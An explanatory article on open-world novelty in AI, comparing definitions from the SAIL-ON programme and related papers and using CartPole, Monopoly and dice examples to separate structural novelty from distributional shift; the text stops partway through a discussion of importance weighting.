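# Open-world novelty in AI: how structural change differs from distributional shift, and why held-out tests miss it

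## What does it mean for an agent to act in an open world?

In artificial intelligence, an open world is one where kinds of objects, properties, actions or rules can appear or change without notice after an agent is deployed. In a closed world, all of these that could matter are fixed before the agent starts. Chess is a closed world. A game may reach a position nobody has seen before, but the bishop still moves diagonally. Coastlines and road networks are open worlds. Novelty is usually defined as a change that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in the agent's model of its world, though researchers have proposed several competing definitions.

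Research on open-world novelty developed into a field between 2019 and 2023, largely under a US defence programme. Much of the experimental work uses games, because experimenters can alter the rules at will and measure how a player's results change.

### Agents and environments

Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, defines an agent as anything that carries out actions that affect its environment over time. A remote-controlled drone meets this definition, but an autonomous agent must also operate independently and without supervision. Autonomy is a matter of degree. A thermostat is autonomous in one very narrow context, and a robot vacuum cleaner in a somewhat wider one. People are at the high end of the scale because they can revise their motives as well as their understanding of the world.

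The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a cycle in which the environment starts each step in some state, w, which covers everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent usually gets only an observation, a partial or noisy reading of that state. It uses its observations so far to maintain an internal state, a running estimate of its situation, and its policy is the rule that turns this estimate into an action, a. The environment then moves to a new state, w′, according to the environment dynamics, usually written p(w′ | w, a), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. The agent receives a new observation and updates its estimate, and the cycle repeats.

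For an underwater vehicle, the state includes its position, the speed of the water and its battery charge. The observations are sonar echoes and camera images, and the actions are motor commands. The dynamics are the physics that determines where the vehicle ends up after a motor command.

Many textbook methods assume that the current state contains all the information the agent needs to make a decision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that agents in real systems often do not observe the full state, and so may need some form of memory. In Murphy's maze example, the agent sees only what is in front of it, and the same view of a door could come from many different places. Partial observation makes open worlds harder because a surprising observation has at least two explanations. The agent may have reached a hidden part of the world it already has a model of, or the world may no longer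 fit the model.

An agent can depend on an environment's dynamics without having an explicit model of them. If it learned its policy by trial and error in one environment, its actions earned rewards under that environment's dynamics and may not earn them under others. An agent can therefore have "implicit" assumptions that no designer wrote down.

### The same-distribution assumption

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. For example, two fair dice can land in 36 equally likely ways. Six of these total 7, so the probability of a 7 is 6/36. Only one totals 2, so the probability of a 2 is 1/36. The distribution's support is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. Here that is the totals from 2 to 12, so 13 is outside the support.

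Most machine learning assumes that all training and test data are independent samples from one identical distribution (Zhou, 2022, *Open-environment machine learning*). "Independent" means that one example carries no information about which example comes next, and "identical" means that the same process, with the same probabilities, produced them all. When the assumption holds, a model's error rate on examples held out from training is a fair estimate of its error rate on future examples.

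In what Zhou calls a close environment, four things stay constant: the data distribution, the list of classes the model has to tell apart, the features (the measurements that describe each example) and the objective. His running example is a system that monitors a forest for disease through sensors on the ground. A system built from summer data will meet a different distribution in winter. An invasive insect may bring a disease that nobody had anticipated, so it isn't on the list of classes. The features also change as sensor batteries run out and new sensors are installed.

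The assumption must be adjusted somewhat for agents, since an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its successive observations are not independent. The nearest equivalent is an environment with fixed dynamics. In *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe a "default" game that does not change during play. All the variation comes from chance, such as dice rolls, and from other players' decisions, so an agent can lose through bad luck or to a better opponent, but not because the game has changed.

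### The vehicle in unfamiliar water

In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) imagines an unmanned underwater vehicle designed to work near the surface in one coastal area, where its controller is reliable. The vehicle then enters a region with different physical characteristics. Unfamiliar kelp can foul its propellers, strong currents could drag it off course, and aggressive predators may attack it. In places the water is murky and sonar reflections are distorted. Near a volcanic vent, the vehicle may encounter upward currents and chemical reactions that degrade its batteries.

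These troubles affect different parts of the cycle. The kelp and the predators are new kinds of thing. The currents alter the dynamics, so a motor command that used to hold a straight course no longer does. Distorted sonar changes only the relation between the state and the observation, so the same seabed produces different readings. The vehicle moved and the sea stayed the same, but the effect on the controller is much as if the sea had changed, because its expertise no longer fits its surroundings.

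Langley turns the example into a general problem, which starts from three things:

- an agent architecture, meaning the general machinery that uses expertise to produce behaviour in a range of environments;
- expertise, hand-written or learned, that supports acceptable performance in those environments;
- limited experience of an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes have made performance worse.

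The task is to find when the changes occurred and what revised expertise would make performance acceptable again.

Under this statement, an agent succeeds if its performance is acceptable, so it could in principle pass without a correct account of what had happened. The change must also harm the agent's performance. Langley notes that recolouring the landscape might have no effect on a robot that collects objects.

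He also splits the work among four components. One performs the task, another monitors by comparing observations with expectations, a third diagnoses, and a fourth repairs the faulty piece of expertise. Diagnosis is a separate step because the same symptom can have several causes. If the vehicle keeps veering to the right, the cause might be a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and the two call for different repairs. Later work, such as *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* by Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, more often uses the terms detection (noticing that something has changed), characterisation (working out what has changed) and adaptation (regaining performance).

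### Why ordinary retraining does not solve it

When a change makes its expertise outdated, an open-world agent has to recognise the change and adapt to it by itself, while it is still at work. Companies that develop self-driving cars instead gather data from large numbers of cars, retrain the software and send out a new version. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) places that practice outside the open-world problem because developers mediate the whole process and it does not happen in real time.

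Experience is scarce too. Reinforcement learning typically needs many practice runs, often millions, which in practice requires a simulator, and nobody has one for a region that nobody foresaw. Langley does not quantify "limited", and the right amount presumably depends on the task. Kejriwal and Thomas expect an agent to adapt within a few games of Monopoly and do not allow it to go offline to retrain. A vehicle with kelp around its propellers may have only minutes to adapt.

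Langley further assumes that the change is reasonably stable. After a brief surge of water, the vehicle can correct its course and return to its old policy, but a permanent current requires a new model of how the vehicle moves. Stability also makes the problem solvable, because the agent must be able to revise its expertise faster than the world changes. Zhou similarly notes that learning from data is not always possible if the distribution can change arbitrarily at every moment. Usually only some aspects of the environment change, so most of what the vehicle's controller has learned about steering and sonar will still be right. This is why Langley considers relearning everything from scratch wasteful as well as slow.

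Zhou argues that simulating possible changes in advance and training on them works only where the designers know, or can at least estimate, what will change and how. That seems right, but it leaves open whether training on a wide enough variety of changes would also prepare an agent for some that nobody listed, which is a question for experiments.

### Other uses of "open world"

The phrase has an older and narrower use in image recognition. In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) wanted a classifier that could label an image as "unknown" instead of forcing it into a familiar class. People would then label the unknown images, and the system would add the new classes without retraining from scratch. Only the list of classes is open here, and the classifier takes no actions in the world.

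In video games, an open world is a large map that the player can roam freely. *Lumine* (2025), from ByteDance, uses the phrase this way to describe an agent that completed a storyline of about five hours in *Genshin Impact*. Such a game is still a closed world under the opening definition if its rules and objects stay as they were in training. The same agent also completed missions in two other games without further training, which comes closer to the problem of novelty. Usage varies between papers, with Kejriwal and Thomas counting the strategy game *StarCraft* among "open-world" games, while *Lumine* puts agents for *StarCraft II* among those confined to closed environments.

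*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) uses the term in a newer sense, for tests that give an AI agent a long, messy, real-world task and study a few runs closely. In the first trial, the agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Such a task may well surprise an agent, but the definition doesn't require any rule or kind of object to change during the task.

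Research on novelty uses the phrase in Holder and colleagues' broader sense, of sudden and unannounced change that an agent must handle alone.

### SAIL-ON

That sense owes a good deal to Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency announced in February 2019. DARPA (2019) contrasted Go and chess, which AI systems had mastered, with the conditions that troops face, such as shifting weather, unfamiliar terrain and an adversary's surprise actions. In its call for proposals that March, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), the agency observed that celebrated programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, had learned from huge amounts of data in which the rules of interaction never changed. It also complained that researchers who studied novelty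 tended to invent the novelties that their own systems faced.

DARPA planned the programme as 42 months of work in three phases. It began in November 2019, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), and ended in 2023, according to Holder and colleagues. Its goals were to develop scientific principles for quantifying and characterising novelty, to create AI systems that act appropriately and effectively in open worlds, and to demonstrate and evaluate those systems in several domains. DARPA selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them, with a firewall between the two groups so that the designers could not prepare for particular changes.

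Much of the field's vocabulary therefore comes from a fairly small group of people. Ted Senator, who managed SAIL-ON, co-wrote the overview with Holder and two others, and Langley's problem statement drew on Senator's description of the programme.

### The rules of Monopoly

One of the SAIL-ON test domains was Monopoly, a board game about buying and renting property. Under Parker Brothers' published rules, players take turns rolling two dice and moving forward by the total around a board that has 40 spaces in the US version. A player who lands on an unowned property may buy it at the printed price, and anyone who lands there afterwards owes the owner rent. Players collect $200 each time they pass the "Go" space and pay tax when they land on either of two tax spaces. Two packs of cards add further luck. A player who cannot pay what they owe is bankrupt and leaves the game, and the last player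 left wins.

Most properties belong to one of eight colour groups. A player who owns every property in a group may charge double rent on those without buildings, and only that player may build there. Each property can hold up to four houses and then a hotel, which raise its rent much further. The player must build evenly, so no property can get a second house until every property in the group has one. Nobody can build on the four railroads, which belong to no colour group, but their rent rises with the number that one player owns.

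Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, are the only two in their colour group. They lie two spaces apart, so a player on Park Place lands on Boardwalk with the next throw only by rolling a double one, a chance of 1 in 36. A player must own both properties before building a house on either. A player who already owns Park Place therefore has good reason to pay well over the printed price for Boardwalk.

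## When does a change count as novelty?

That reason to overpay disappears if Boardwalk turns from blue to lime green, a colour no other property has. Boardwalk and Park Place then each form a colour group of their own, so anyone who buys either one can start building on it at once. Kejriwal and Thomas, who devised the example, contrast it with a board on which both properties turn lime green. The two still form a pair on that board, so an agent that can handle an unfamiliar colour name can keep playing as before.

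Researchers disagree about whether both changes are novelties, and about how to classify sensor faults and changes that an agent cannot see. They disagree partly because they use the word "novelty" for different purposes.

### A violated assumption

Under SAIL-ON's working definition, from DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, a situation is novel if it breaks a stated or unstated assumption in the agent's model of the external world. That model covers the environment, any other agents and how they all interact. Kejriwal and Thomas call this definition good but very broad, and for their own experiments they narrow it to an agreed set of categories.

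Under this definition, the same change can be a novelty for one agent and not for another. If an agent's model stores the colour of every property, both repaintings violate it, but if the model stores only which properties belong together, the second repainting does not.

Later papers also differ over whose assumptions matter. *NovPhy* (2023), which describes a test environment for physical reasoning, still refers to the agent's model. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) refers only to "assumptions about the agents, the environment, or their interactions", without specifying who holds them. Holder and colleagues refer to conditions that the designers did not anticipate or the training data did not cover. Like Langley, they also require the change to degrade the agent's performance.

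These differences matter most in three hard cases, which Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, pose as opening questions:

- a noticeable change in the world that has no effect on the agent's performance;
- a change that affects performance but that the agent cannot directly perceive;
- a random sensor error that produces an unexpected reading although the world has not changed.

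Under SAIL-ON's definition, the first case counts if the agent had assumed otherwise. The second also counts, since an assumption can be false without the agent finding out. The third is unclear. If the agent's model of the world includes how its sensors behave, the error violates an assumption. If not, the model is still correct and only the reading is wrong. Holder and colleagues require harm, which excludes the first case but still leaves the third unclear.

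### World, observation and agent

Boult and colleagues give the hard cases separate labels instead of a single yes or no. Their framework follows the cycle of state, observation and action from reinforcement learning. Their worked example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to balance a pole hinged to it.

The framework has three spaces. The world space contains the possible states of the world. In CartPole, a world state, w, includes gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length, the strength of a push (normally 10) and any constant sideways force on the cart (normally 0). It also includes the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing.

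The observation space contains what the agent can receive, which in CartPole is only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A perceptual operator, P, turns a world state w into an observation, x = P(w). It represents the sensors and any processing outside the agent. Two world states that differ only in ways P leaves out look identical to the agent.

The agent space contains the agent's internal states. A recognition function takes the new observation and the current internal state, and returns the next internal state and an action. Some internal states may mean "this is novel", and an agent without such a state cannot flag novelty.

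Boult and colleagues add a record of experience, E, which lists every world state the agent has been through. The record is kept outside the agent and, unlike the agent's memory, includes things the agent has forgotten or never noticed. Only an "oracle" with access to the true states can consult it. In an experiment, the oracle is the experimenter.

To compare a new state with the record, the experimenter needs a dissimilarity function, which takes two states and returns a non-negative number measuring how much they differ in ways that matter to the task. Two distinct states can therefore have a dissimilarity of zero. The world space has one such function, D_w, and the observation space has another, D_o. Each has a threshold, δ_w or δ_o, that depends on the task and the user's needs.

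A state v is a world novelty if

min { D_w(w, v) : w in E } > δ_w

where E is the record up to the previous step. In words, v must differ by more than the threshold from even the most similar state in the record. Suppose that an underwater vehicle has met currents of every speed up to 0.5 metres per second, that dissimilarity is simply the difference in speed, and that the threshold is 0.3. A current of 0.7 is not a novelty, because it is only 0.2 away from the nearest entry. A current of 1.2 is 0.7 away, so it is one.

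Observation novelty uses the same inequality with D_o and δ_o, so it compares states after they have passed through the perceptual operator. Agent novelty, which uses no inequality, occurs when the recognition function cannot match an observation to any of the agent's ordinary internal states, or returns a state that means "novel". If the agent confidently mistakes an unfamiliar thing for a familiar one, there is no agent novelty.

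Because the record grows, a change does not stay novel. Once the current of 1.2 is in the record, an identical current is no longer novel under the inequality, even if the vehicle has not yet learned to steer in it. The inequality also does not separate structural change from distributional shift. Boult and colleagues point out that if a world state includes the probabilities of items, a change in those probabilities can be a world novelty even though no new kind of object appears.

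A separate quantity, regret, measures harm. It is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. World regret depends on the true state of the world, so only the oracle can compute it, while observation regret depends on what the agent could observe. The two can differ because the best decision on limited information can still turn out badly.

### The pole under changed physics

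To apply the framework to CartPole, Boult and colleagues first needed a sensible measure of dissimilarity. The plain distance between two states would not do. It depends on the choice of units, and it would register a difference between two runs in the same world that merely started with the pole at different angles. They compared predictions instead:

D_o(w, v) = average of [ P(T(M(w, x), a)) − P(T(M(v, x), a)) ]²

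Here w is the original world and v is the changed one. M(w, x) is world w with its observable part set to x, T is the rule that produces the next state, and a is the push that an optimal agent from the original world would choose. The calculation takes a situation x that this agent reached in the changed world, applies the same push under the old and new physics, measures the distance between the next observations, and averages that distance over all the situations the agent reached. If the physics has not changed, the result is zero.

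The agent in the experiment was near-optimal and looked one step ahead. It simulated a push left and a push right, then chose the one it predicted would bring the pole closer to upright and motionless. It gave almost all the weight to the pole's angle, a little to how fast the angle was changing, and none to the cart's position. It was non-adaptive, so it kept using the original values for gravity and every other parameter when they were no longer correct.

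Boult and colleagues placed agents that assumed one set of physical values in worlds that had another. The measured dissimilarity grew with the gap between the assumed and true values, both for the strength of the push and for the sideways force. But to the researchers' surprise, the agent balanced the pole just as well under reasonable changes to gravity, the pole's length or the strength of the push. A sideways force did reduce its performance, and the drop was larger the further the force was from the assumed value.

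The likely explanation is that the agent can only push left or right, so its predictions only have to rank those two actions correctly. With the wrong value for gravity or pole length, the agent misjudges how quickly the pole will tip, but pushing right is still the better action when the pole leans right. A sideways force acts in one direction even when the pole is upright, so it can change which push is better. If the force drives the cart to the right, the agent should probably push left, but an agent that assumes there is no such force will not account for it.

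The agent can tolerate only some changes. A push that is too weak cannot counter gravity, and one that is too strong immediately swings the pole out of bounds. If the sideways force is stronger than the push, the pole falls whatever the agent does.

A change can therefore be measurable without doing harm. A monitor that tracked only the agent's score would miss a moderate change in the strength of the push, while one that tracked prediction errors could detect it but would raise an alarm when no response was needed.

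Regret covers only the loss that a better choice would have avoided, so a change can do harm without causing regret. When the sideways force is stronger than the push, for example, the pole eventually falls whatever the agent does. No choice is better than any other, so the regret is zero.

CartPole is a toy problem, and the result probably depends on the agent having only two pushes to choose from. An agent that had to decide exactly how hard to push might well suffer from a wrong value for gravity. But Holder and colleagues report that in some of SAIL-ON's larger tests, too, some non-adaptive agents kept up their performance because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed. This makes it awkward to define novelty as requiring degraded performance, because whether a change qualifies then depends on which agent encounters it.

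### Six subtypes of novelty

Boult and colleagues combine the three types of novelty with regret to define further subtypes, six of which are the most important. The examples of the second cart and the transmission glitch also come from their work.

| Subtype | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | World, observation and agent novelty all occur | A Monopoly agent used to two dice sees three and flags the change |
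| Imperceptible | World novelty without observation novelty | A second cart, which the agent cannot see and which never affects the first, gets a longer pole |
| Faux | Observation or agent novelty without world novelty | A transmission glitch corrupts the image of a static scene that the camera has viewed before |
| Ignored | World or observation novelty that the agent does not flag | A classifier labels an animal of an unfamiliar species as a familiar one |
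| Managed | World novelty with minimal effect on the agent's regret | The pushes in CartPole become somewhat stronger |
| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret differ significantly | An experimenter penalises an agent that cannot see colours for not reporting that the cart has changed colour |

The labels can overlap. The stronger push is a managed novelty that is also unanimous if the agent flags it and ignored if it doesn't. The change to the second cart is both imperceptible and managed. That change becomes a nuisance novelty if the experimenter also grades the agent on detecting it, because the grade then depends on something the agent cannot observe.

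Nuisance novelties can distort an experiment's results, and Boult and colleagues advise experimenters to avoid them or allow for them in their scoring. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, give the example of the cart's colour, which their agent cannot detect because it receives positions and velocities instead of images. They also criticise the original framework for ignoring random variation and being too imprecise to apply directly, and they propose a statistical test for cases where the disagreement comes from a failure to detect. Under this test, a change is a nuisance if the agent's regret stays within two standard deviations of a baseline agent's average in the normal world, while the world regret moves more than two standard deviations from its own normal average.

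### The hard cases under this framework

A visible change that does not matter will often be a managed novelty, but whether it counts as a novelty at all depends on the dissimilarity function. If Boardwalk and Park Place both turn lime green, a function that compares colours would put the new board over the threshold, making the change a novelty with no regret. A function that compares what players can buy and build would return zero, so the change would not be a novelty.

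When an agent cannot see a harmful change, it matters whether it can see the effects. In CartPole, the agent never observes the sideways force, but it does observe the cart and pole moving in ways it did not predict. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* similarly describes a tennis ball that looks ordinary but is bouncier than any the agent has met, so nothing appears wrong until the ball lands. In both examples, the change soon becomes an observation novelty as well as a world novelty.

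A harmful change is imperceptible only if it damages something the agent does not observe. If the underwater vehicle had no battery gauge, it could pass a volcanic vent without detecting that chemicals were degrading its batteries, and the first evidence might be its motors stopping. Under the framework, the change is a world novelty from the start, with high world regret, even though the agent has nothing to react to.

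Whether a sensor error counts as a world novelty depends on the version of the framework. The preprint of *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) lets the perceptual operator change over time. A faulty sensor then leaves the world state unchanged, and the strange reading is a faux novelty. The conference version includes the condition of the hardware in the world state. A lasting fault therefore changes the world state, and it can count as a world novelty if the dissimilarity function gives it enough weight. A momentary glitch would presumably remain a faux novelty in both versions.

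The framework does not settle the hard cases until someone chooses the functions and thresholds. Boult and colleagues accept this and write of "theories" in the plural, because each set of choices produces a different theory and any task has infinitely many. A later book edited by Boult and Scheirer (2024), *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, has separate chapters for two- and three-dimensional CartPole, image classification, handwriting recognition, text and Monopoly, each with its own measures of dissimilarity and regret.

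The framework's main benefit is that researchers have to state their choices. Two teams that disagree about the lime-green board can trace the disagreement to their dissimilarity functions. Boult and colleagues also designed the framework so that researchers can judge a given state without generating novelties, since they contend that any set of changes a procedure can generate is a closed world.

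### Novelty relative to memory and reasoning

Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021), in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, tie novelty more closely to the agent. They argue that things in the world are not novel in themselves, and that novelty is "in the eye of the beholder". Something is novel for an agent if the agent cannot recall having met it and cannot work it out from what it knows. This gives four cases:

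- The agent has met the thing and remembers it, so it is not novel.
- The agent has never met it but has already derived it from its knowledge, so it will not be novel when it appears.
- The agent could derive it in principle, but only with more time than it has, so in practice it is novel.
- The agent could not derive it at all, so it is novel.

This view can give the opposite answer to that of Boult and colleagues, whose record lies outside the agent. Suppose a vehicle encountered kelp last month but has since forgotten it. The kelp is in the record, so it is not a world novelty, but for Muhammad and colleagues it is novel again. It will be novel at every encounter until the vehicle forms a lasting memory of it.

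The reverse can happen with the lone lime-green Boardwalk. An agent that has only played on the standard board has no record of anything like it. But if the agent can reason from the rules, it might already have worked out that the owner of a one-property colour group can build immediately. The change would then be a world novelty by Boult and colleagues' definition but not a novelty by Muhammad and colleagues' definition.

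For Muhammad and colleagues, the agent first determines that something is novel and later works out whether it is beneficial, detrimental or irrelevant to the task. A change with no observable effects gives the agent nothing to recall or derive, so it seems that the change can't be novel to the agent until its effects appear. Muhammad and colleagues also list sensor failure among the faults that can cause novelty even in a closed world.

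A practical drawback of their definition is that experimenters would have to know what an agent remembers and can infer. Muhammad and colleagues note that typical machine-learning tests avoid this by using the designers' idea of novelty, which is whatever appears in the test data but not in the training data. Something can be novel in this sense even if a particular agent can't tell the difference.

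### A difference between two environments

Other researchers define novelty without reference to the agent's experience. Langley had proposed characterising environments and the ways they can change, and Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) developed this idea into a formal language in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*. They define novelty as the difference between an original environment and a modified one, whether the change is to the dynamics or to the process that draws starting situations.

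On this view, novelty is a difference between two environments rather than an event at a particular moment, so it cannot wear off. A permanent current still counts as novel after the vehicle has spent a year in it. A change that no agent can observe also counts, because the two environments still differ. This makes the second of the three hard cases easy to decide.

Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot describe what an agent is able to observe, so it also cannot describe a change in observability, such as a robot gaining or losing track of its location through a GPS sensor. A sensor error in an unchanged world is outside the language's scope.

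The definition does not depend on any agent's history, but they acknowledge that a change's category can depend on how someone chooses to describe the environment. An agent that has learned its own description might classify the same change differently from a human, even if both descriptions fit everything observed so far.

*Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation* (Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, counts a change as novelty if it alters the environment's dynamics or the observations that a particular agent receives. This definition depends on what the agent can sense and do, but not on its knowledge or policy. A lasting sensor fault therefore qualifies, but a random error that was always possible does not, because it leaves the probabilities of the different readings unchanged.

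Dannenhauer and colleagues then ask separately whether a change is worth learning about. They use three tests:

- Relevance: at least one policy has a different expected performance in the two environments.
- Noticeability: by following some policy, the agent will almost always get a sequence of observations that it would almost never have got in the original environment.
- Controllability: some policy does better in the modified environment than the policy that was best in the original.

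These tests separate changes in CartPole that look similar from the agent's score alone. A moderate change in gravity is relevant, because a clumsy policy such as always pushing left would drop the pole at a different time than before. But it is not controllable if the old policy is still the best available. A moderate sideways force passes all three tests, because an agent can do better by taking the force into account. A sideways force stronger than the agent's push is relevant and noticeable but not controllable, because the agent has no better option.

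Dannenhauer and colleagues call a change that passes all three tests "learnable" and set the rest aside as uninteresting because, they argue, unlearnable changes would have no effect on agents. This seems to conflict with one of their own examples, an unobservable event that destroys the agent at once. The agent can't learn from such an event but is still affected by it, and the people who deployed the agent would want to know how likely the event was. The paper's experiments used only one of the three tests, relevance.

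Clary (2023), in *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty*, proposes a related definition, in which a novelty is an intervention that replaces part of the original environment's causal model. This definition is appealing because the unchanged parts may still support correct predictions. For example, if only the sideways force has changed in CartPole, an agent's knowledge of how a push moves the cart should still be useful. The paper is a plan for a dissertation, in which Clary proposes to investigate when such knowledge might transfer.

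### What each view allows

Suppose one Monopoly agent has trained only on the standard board, and another on thousands of boards with shuffled colour groups. Both then face the lone lime-green Boardwalk. According to Boult and colleagues, this is probably a world novelty for the first agent but may not be novel at all for the second, which has seen many similar boards. An experimenter can learn from this how well each agent's experience had prepared it.

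It also means that the two agents have not faced the same novelty, so their scores do not show which copes better with novelty in general. Molineaux and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of agent-relative definitions. They argue that, strictly, two agents can be compared on the "same" novelty only if their prior experiences are identical. Under the environment-based view, both agents face one well-defined change from the standard board, and an experimenter can compare how much each agent's results worsen. But if the second agent does better, the experimenter cannot tell from this comparison whether it adapted during play or had seen something similar in training.

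SAIL-ON's experiments drew on both views. The evaluators defined novelties as changes to a test environment, so they could compare a novelty-aware agent with a baseline agent on the same change. The firewall between evaluators and designers made it less likely that an agent had been prepared for that change.

The agent-relative view is harder to apply when nobody outside a company knows what an agent's training data contained, because the experimenter cannot reconstruct what the agent has already encountered. One alternative is to define novelty relative to a strategy that has already worked, as *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) does for agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

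## How does structural novelty differ from distributional shift?

A distributional shift is a change in how often known outcomes, inputs or situations occur, while the set of possibilities stays the same. Structural novelty is a change in what exists, what properties things have, how they behave or how the agent's inputs encode them. Either can cause a strategy that used to work to fail. The difference is clear with dice but harder to see in other cases, and researchers have defined the boundary in at least three ways.

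### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The standard classification of shifts comes from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples to predict a label Y from an input X. It starts from P(X, Y), the probability of each combination of input and label, which factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Here P(Y | X) is the probability of a label given an input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which concerns software that predicts students' answers, names three types of shift according to which factor changes:

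- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same.
- Concept drift: P(Y | X) changes and P(X) stays the same.

In Zhou's forest, X is a set of sensor readings and Y is whether a tree is diseased. If a wet year produces more damp readings, but a tree at a given level of damp is as likely to be diseased as before, this is covariate shift. If an infection spreads but diseased trees give the same readings as before, it is label shift. If foresters start to count mild infections as disease, the same readings get different labels, which is concept drift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that concept drift can arise wherever people define classes relative to some frame of reference. Some papers call concept drift "concept shift" and label shift "prior probability shift".

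Even a pure label shift can mislead a system. Suppose a sensor gives a warning for 90% of diseased trees and 10% of healthy ones. When 2% of trees are diseased, a tree with a warning has about a 16% chance of being diseased, so a system that disregards single warnings is usually right. When 20% are diseased, the chance is 69%, and the same system is usually wrong. The sensor's error rates haven't changed, so updating the share of diseased trees is enough to correct the system. Concept drift is perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, according to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, because P(Y | X) is what a supervised system tries to learn.

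These formulas do not rule out new possibilities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates label shift with a diagram in which a new class appears. If an invasive insect brings an unknown disease to the forest, P(Y) for that disease rises from zero. But label shift also requires P(X | Y) to stay the same, and there was no earlier P(X | Y) for a disease that no tree had. Open-world researchers would call this a class novelty.

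### Two changes to the dice

Kejriwal and Thomas, in a paper posted in 2025 that describes work from about 2020, contrast structural novelty with the changes usually studied in research on concept drift and anomaly detection. They argue that when novelty is structural, observations are few and discrete, and are hard to interpret within a purely quantitative or mathematical framework. They offer no theory of the difference, but they call some novelty "more" structural than distributional, which suggests that the difference is one of degree. Their examples include a heavily biased die and an extra die.

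Suppose that one die becomes loaded, so that it shows a six half the time and each of the other faces a tenth of the time. All six faces are still possible, so the support has not changed. The usual measure of how far a new distribution is from an old one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(new ‖ old) = sum over all outcomes x of new(x) × log₂ [ new(x) / old(x) ]

For the loaded die compared with a fair one, this is

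½ × log₂ 3 + 5 × (1/10) × log₂ 0.6 = 0.79 − 0.37 = 0.42 bits per roll.

Each six triples the odds that the die is loaded, and each other face multiplies them by 0.6. An agent that starts at even odds and sees five sixes in ten rolls ends at about 19 to 1. It needs about 16 typical rolls to reach 100 to 1 if it is already testing for this particular bias. An agent that must also work out which faces have become more common will need more rolls.

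Once the agent notices the change, it only needs to update the probabilities of the faces, because its model of the game still has two six-sided dice. For example, the chance of moving from Park Place to Boardwalk in one throw falls from 1/36 to 1/60.

Suppose instead that both dice are fair but players must throw a third. Of the 216 equally likely throws, 56 total more than 12. The old distribution gave those totals zero probability, so the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. A single total of 13 or more proves that the old model is wrong. An agent that could see the dice would notice the third die at once. An agent that saw only the totals would wait about four throws on average for a total above 12, with a 95% chance of seeing one within ten.

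The infinity means only that something formerly impossible can now happen. A trick die that produced a 13 once in a million throws would also give an infinite divergence. The infinity disappears if the agent's old model reserves a little probability for surprises. If it reserves one chance in a thousand for "any other total", a throw above 12 is 259 times as likely with three dice as under the model, so one such throw gives 8 bits of evidence, about as much as 19 rolls of the loaded die.

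The agent can detect the third die quickly, but it needs more than new probabilities. A model that lists totals from 2 to 12 has no entry for 13 and still includes 2, which is now impossible to roll. A player on Park Place therefore cannot land on Boardwalk, two spaces ahead, with the next throw.

The best strategy changes as well. Kejriwal and Thomas point out that opponents become less likely to land on one property of a colour group straight after another, which lowers the expected income from owning a group. They add that owning all four railroads still pays well. The railroads are ten spaces apart, and the chance of throwing exactly ten rises from 8.3% with two dice to 12.5% with three. The average throw also rises from 7 to 10.5, so players go round the board in fewer throws and collect their $200 more often. An agent could detect the change from the first throw of 13 without working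 out any of these effects.

The third die also shows that the claim about quantitative frameworks is too strong, since simple arithmetic describes the change completely. The agent has difficulty because it cannot work out this arithmetic from the frequencies it recorded before the change.

Quick detection is not a reliable sign of structural change either. If the rent for hotels changes, players can't discover this through play until one of them has built a hotel and another has landed on it.

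### Drawing the line at new possibilities

The simplest way to distinguish structural novelty from distributional shift is by whether the support changes. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) separate shifts that change only the distribution from those that also change its support. The old and new supports may match exactly, either may contain the other, or they may partly overlap. They match with the loaded die but only partly overlap with the third die, since totals from 3 to 12 are possible before and after, 2 is possible only before, and 13 to 18 are possible only after.

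The distinction matters in practice for importance weighting, a standard technique that reuses old data by giving each example the weight new(x) / old(x). Suppose an agent has a long record of rolls of a fair die, which average 3.5. If it counts each six three times and each other face 0.6 times, the weighted average is 4.5, which is correct for the loaded die even though the record contains no rolls of it.

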